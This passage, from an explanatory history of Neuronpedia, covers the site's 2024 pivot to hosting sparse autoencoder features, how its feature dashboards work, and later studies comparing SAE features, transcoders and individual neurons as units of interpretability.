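Bloom and Lin began working together on what Neuronpedia should become. In a new funding request on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin called the plan a "significant pivot" from crowdsourcing through a game. Bloom would test the site in his own research, help decide what to build first, bring in other researchers, and train more SAEs. Lin, who was working more than 70 hours a week, would do the rest, which at that point meant all of the coding, design, maintenance and fundraising.

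Lin later said that the game had been interesting but served only one part of one research question, and that he wanted to help more researchers with a wider range of work. There were also too many features for the game to cover, although he doesn't mention this. Players had written more than 10,000 explanations in several months, and the site now had more than half a million features. Lin had originally paid $0.24 to score an explanation, and at that price, scoring one for each of Bloom's features would have cost about $71,000.

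He did not have $71,000. His funding ran out on 9 February 2024, and he began paying for the site himself. The earlier money had included the $2,500 from Manifund and, it seems, a grant of $25,000 from another funder. He now asked for $250,000 for one year:

- about $90,000 for taxes
- $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases
- $3,000 a month for contractors and possibly an intern
- $5,000 to $7,000 a month for his own living costs

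He wrote that this was close to the minimum and that $500,000 would be ideal. He promised two technical notes by October, each with three case studies of how Neuronpedia had sped up someone's research. That was a more demanding standard than the number of explanations players had written.

Lin had also applied to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing risks from advanced AI. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Neuronpedia a year of funding.

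### The announcement of 25 March

Lin and Bloom publicly announced the new Neuronpedia on 25 March 2024. Lin was working on it full-time, and Bloom was helping with overall direction and product management. They argued mainly that Neuronpedia could do the engineering work once and host the results for everyone. An SAE turns even a small model into hundreds of thousands of features, each of which needs a page, storage, an explanation and a record of what people learn about it. Doing this separately would slow some research groups down and stop others altogether. The site already had a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small's attention layers, which Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page dates to the same month.

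The game was based on the finding that people could explain neurons better than GPT-4, but the site now used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model, to explain Bloom's features. Lin and Bloom admitted that these explanations were "not currently amazing". They had accepted worse explanations to cover far more features, and hoped to improve the explanations later. They described Neuronpedia as an experiment in whether a shared platform could speed up useful research, not as an AI safety organization, and they expected to throw away some of what they built.

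This was modeled on biology, where researchers rely on shared databases of genes, proteins and diseases. Bloom had made a bolder comparison to biology in February, when he likened SAEs to DNA sequencing. He wrote that knowing a genome does not cure a disease, but that some treatments would be impossible to discover without that kind of knowledge.

The analogy is a good argument for shared infrastructure but a weaker description of SAEs. Two laboratories that sequence the same genome should get the same result, whereas two SAEs trained on the same model can find different features. Bloom knew this, and had told the critic of his loss figures that researchers should train many SAEs on the same model and check that the results agree, just as biologists repeat their measurements. In March 2024 nobody had yet shown that the results would agree well enough for a database of features to last as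 long as a database of genes.

The announcement included the question "what if SAEs suck?" Lin and Bloom answered that they were cautiously optimistic but did not take it for granted that SAEs would solve the problems they cared about. If SAEs were bad, they hoped the site would help people find out quickly, by comparing SAEs with other methods and by making it easy to look for text that contradicted a feature's explanation. This answer was reasonable, but it depended on the site having something to compare SAEs with. Lin could run his January test only because the site had both neurons and features.

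A reader asked how Lin and Bloom would notice a subtler failure, in which SAEs discover patterns in the text, such as words that tend to occur together, rather than the parts that the model itself uses. The resulting features could look sensible on every page of Neuronpedia and still explain little about how the model works. The reply was that Lin and Bloom would first need to define the question more clearly.

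## Feature dashboards at the centre, and the return of neurons, 2024 to 2026

Once the game was gone, almost everything on Neuronpedia depended on one kind of page, the feature dashboard. Its layout came from Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" through SAE Vis, Callum McDougall's software for making the same kind of page for other people's SAEs. Neuronpedia combined SAE Vis with a database of activating text, so every feature had a permanent page anyone could open, link to and test.

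### The parts of a dashboard

Neuronpedia's page for feature 20224 in Bloom's layer 2 SAE has no explanation and no top activations, because the feature is dead. But it still lists ten tokens that the feature promotes, including "ItemImage", "respected" and "inches", and ten that it suppresses, including "zzle" and "witz". These lists are computed from the weights of the SAE and the model, so they don't depend on the feature ever activating. The rest of a dashboard comes from running text through the model.

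For Bloom's features, that text is 24,576 passages from OpenWebText, each 128 tokens long, or about 3.1 million tokens in total. The top activations come from this sample, as does the activation density, which is the share of tokens on which the feature was active. Feature 20224 has an activation density of 0.000%.

The sample is large enough for most features. A feature that activates once in 10,000 tokens, in the middle of the range Bloom wanted, should activate about 315 times in the sample. One that activates once in a million tokens should do so only about three times, and if its activations are scattered at random, it has about a 4% chance of never activating in the sample. An empty page is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that a feature is dead.

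The promoted and suppressed tokens show the feature's direct effect on the output. As its last step, GPT-2 small compares the residual stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the result is the token's logit, a score that the model then converts into a probability. If *d* is the feature's direction and *w* is the vector for some token, then, leaving aside a final rescaling step, each unit of activation changes that token's logit by

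*w* · *d*

The largest value for feature 20224 is 0.70, for "ItemImage". Adding 0.70 to a logit roughly doubles the token's odds of coming next. However, the formula ignores the ten layers between this SAE and the output, any of which could use the feature in a way that changes the result, so the lists are more informative for features near the end of the model. They partly answer Adam's objection to the 2023 game, since they show some of what a feature writes, but they don't show how later layers use it.

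The automatic explanation comes next, and some pages now have a second one from GPT-4o mini beside the original from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two explanations for feature 26 in layer 5 agree: "mentions of blog posts" and "references to blog posts and related content". Those for feature 496 in layer 9 differ: "internet links or technical terms" and "references to technical specifications and product details". The feature may be polysemantic, or one of the explanations may be wrong. Neither has a score, so a visitor has to judge them by reading the examples or generate a third explanation with a newer model.

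Visitors can check such guesses in the test box. They type in some text, a server runs it through the model and the SAE, and the page shows the feature's activation on each token. Lin and Bloom considered this crucial because top activations can mislead. Lin had already seen, for example, that the feature GPT-4 explained as being about love also responded to "hate".

### Tools that use the same record

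Each feature's label consists of the model, the SAE and the feature's number. For example, "gpt2-small, 0-res-jb, 0" identifies the first feature in Bloom's first SAE. The site's other tools use the record stored under each label.

Neuronpedia has several kinds of search. One is the search by text that Lin used in his test with the *Odyssey*. Another lists the top features for each token separately. On the page for Bloom's layer 6 SAE, this search has a density threshold of 0.75%, which keeps features that are active on a large share of tokens from crowding the results. A third searches the explanations by meaning, without running the model, so people searching for the right concept may never find a feature that has a bad explanation.

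Steering uses the feature's direction instead of its examples. While the model is writing, the site adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

*r*′ = *r* + *s* × *d*

Here *r* is the original activation vector and *s* is a strength the visitor chooses. If a feature really represents blog posts, a positive *s* should push the model towards writing about them. This tests how the feature affects the model's output, which top activations alone can't show.

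Visitors can also collect features in lists, comment on them, and embed a dashboard in another web page. The API gives programs access to the same data. In its first version, users could get a feature's record in a machine-readable format by slightly changing the dashboard's address. Lin asked one user not to do this 100,000 times in a loop and offered to send large datasets directly. Neuronpedia dates the API to March 2024 and describes it as the world's first for interpretability.

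This common structure helped the site grow quickly from about 295,000 dashboards for Bloom's features in early 2024. By March 2025, Lin counted more than 60 million features and other entries from 11 models, with over 50 million explanations. One of the main additions was Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In autumn 2026, the home page listed 40 models.

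### Good explanations of untrained models

In March 2024, a reader asked Lin and Bloom whether SAEs might only be finding patterns in text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported results relevant to this question in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, after training SAEs on models that had learned little or nothing.

The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version had random numbers in place of all its weights, another kept only the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training. As a control on which explanations should fail, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even the same word was represented by a different vector each time.

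Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature. They then gave Llama the explanation and some text with certain tokens marked, and asked whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. This test takes less compute than predicting every activation, as OpenAI's simulator did.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Among the smallest models, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model. So the scores have some use, but they became less informative as the models got larger.

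This is probably because a random network still processes each word consistently. For example, "insight" always produces the same pattern at the input, which later layers scramble but don't erase, so an SAE can find a feature for it. Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features in the randomized models usually responded to one or a few, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as expected if the model is forming more abstract concepts.

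This weakens Lin's January 2024 comparison of features with neurons, because a single-word feature from a random network could easily pass his test of matching top tokens. It also suggests that when every top activation on a dashboard is on the same word, a correct explanation is poor evidence that the model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues concluded that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find anything real in trained models, but they did not conclude that SAEs find nothing real.

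### Features that miss their own concept

A dashboard shows where a feature activated, but not where it should have activated and didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured these misses. They collected 15 activating snippets for each feature and asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten more like them. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. The prompt included no explanation of the feature, so a bad explanation could not lower the sensitivity score.

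Tian and colleagues applied this test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, over three times as many as all 12 of Bloom's SAEs combined. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 were suitable for the test. The others activated too rarely or stopped responding when the snippets were shortened. Most of the 2,061 did well. Among the 1,347 with very good explanation scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

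To check whether the new texts were at fault, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts, so flaws in the new texts didn't explain the failures.

Tian and colleagues wrote that "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 out of 1,347 is only 6%. The rate could be different among the four-fifths of features that they had to leave out. A more worrying result for a growing database is that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, across seven types of SAE. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific feature is already active. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as it did with the missing color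 feature in Lin's test. Visitors can find a miss with the test box only if they think to enter text that the feature fails to activate on.

### Small circuits made of neurons

While these studies found faults in features, other researchers returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons are needed to account for a particular behavior. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are", not "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on that choice, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages.

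About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and SAE features did no better for the same number of units. Arora and colleagues identified two reasons why earlier comparisons had favored SAEs. First, researchers had often used the MLP's output, which mixes all its neurons together. Switching to the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual method of estimating influence was too noisy, and a better one closed the rest of the gap.

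Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method identified 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and grouped them under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have an understandable job. But the other 234 neurons were harder to interpret, and the researchers acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to follow easily.

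### Learned features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations. The neuron copies were a minority of each transcoder's features, but in late layers they typically accounted for over half of all feature activations.

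They then trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both.

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Of these, copies of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

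In the largest pair, only about 2% of features recurred. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations count separately, so making the dictionary 30 times larger produced about as many stable units as the layer already had. This fits poorly with the analogy to gene databases. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test residual-stream SAEs like Bloom's, although they cite earlier work in which SAEs with different starting weights also learned mostly different features.

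Transcoders still had advantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature had its top activation on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. They also found that Gemma used three polysemantic neurons in one layer to translate the Russian word for "red", the color Lin had searched for in 2024. The transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features, some of them specifically about red.

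### Why the comparisons disagree

In its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic had found randomly chosen SAE features more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons. This result and that of Arora and colleagues can both be right. A random sample shows what a typical neuron is like, and includes many that hardly matter on a given text, whereas Arora and colleagues looked for the few neurons that matter most for one behavior. A group of 200 neurons can control a verb even if nobody can say what each one means.

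How neurons compare with transcoder features also depends on the range of activations tested. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easy it is to tell one unit's activating text from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their top activations, but clearly worse when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron can therefore seem to represent a single concept on its Neuronpedia page and still be polysemantic at lower activations.

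Researchers now also dispute whether the lower activations matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert MLPs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Descriptions written by AI agents also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which contains few near misses. The same weakness allowed "the word 'cat'" to score so well in the 2023 game.

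inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model has far more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. For someone trying to read them, the number matters more than the share.

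Newer models may also have neurons that are easier to interpret. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in these studies have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may have made neurons sparser. Cammarata co-authored the OpenAI paper that supplied Lin's scoring method. He now argues, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous polysemantic neurons in an early image model. He blames ordinary design problems, and reports that after he fixed them, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Neither argument shows that the neurons of GPT-2 small, which has the older, ungated kind of MLP, are easy to interpret.

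*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text on two unrelated topics, the author of the Gospel of John and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. In both cases it promotes the token "John", which its automatic description doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Judging neurons by what they add is an easier standard than the one Neuronpedia's players applied, since it allows a neuron to respond to unrelated texts. But the findings support what Adam said in 2023, that a page of top activations leaves out half of what a neuron does.

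In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on practical tasks. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they needed no extra training.

### Neuronpedia publishes neurons again

On 9 November 2026, the day before Tigges and colleagues published their paper, Neuronpedia released 8.6 million neurons from nine models. The site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced them in a post titled "'Neuron'pedia and ICA Lens", along with 1.3 million "community explanations". These explanations would cover at most 15% of the neurons. There are about 130 times as many of them as players submitted in the 2023 game, so language models almost certainly wrote most of them.

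The site had already been moving beyond SAEs, adding a tool for tracing circuits in June 2025 and several more tools in 2026, including two methods from researchers at Anthropic. Natural language autoencoders, which Lin and colleagues announced on the blog in May, turn a model's activations into text. The Jacobian lens, added to Neuronpedia in July, is meant to reveal reasoning steps that a model doesn't write down. *ICA Lens* (2026), the other half of the November release, revives independent component analysis as a faster way to find interpretable directions. Cunningham and colleagues had compared this method, among others, with SAEs in 2023.

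GPT-2 small was among the models in the new release. Its Neuronpedia page now lists "MLP Neurons" as a searchable collection alongside Bloom's SAEs and OpenAI's.
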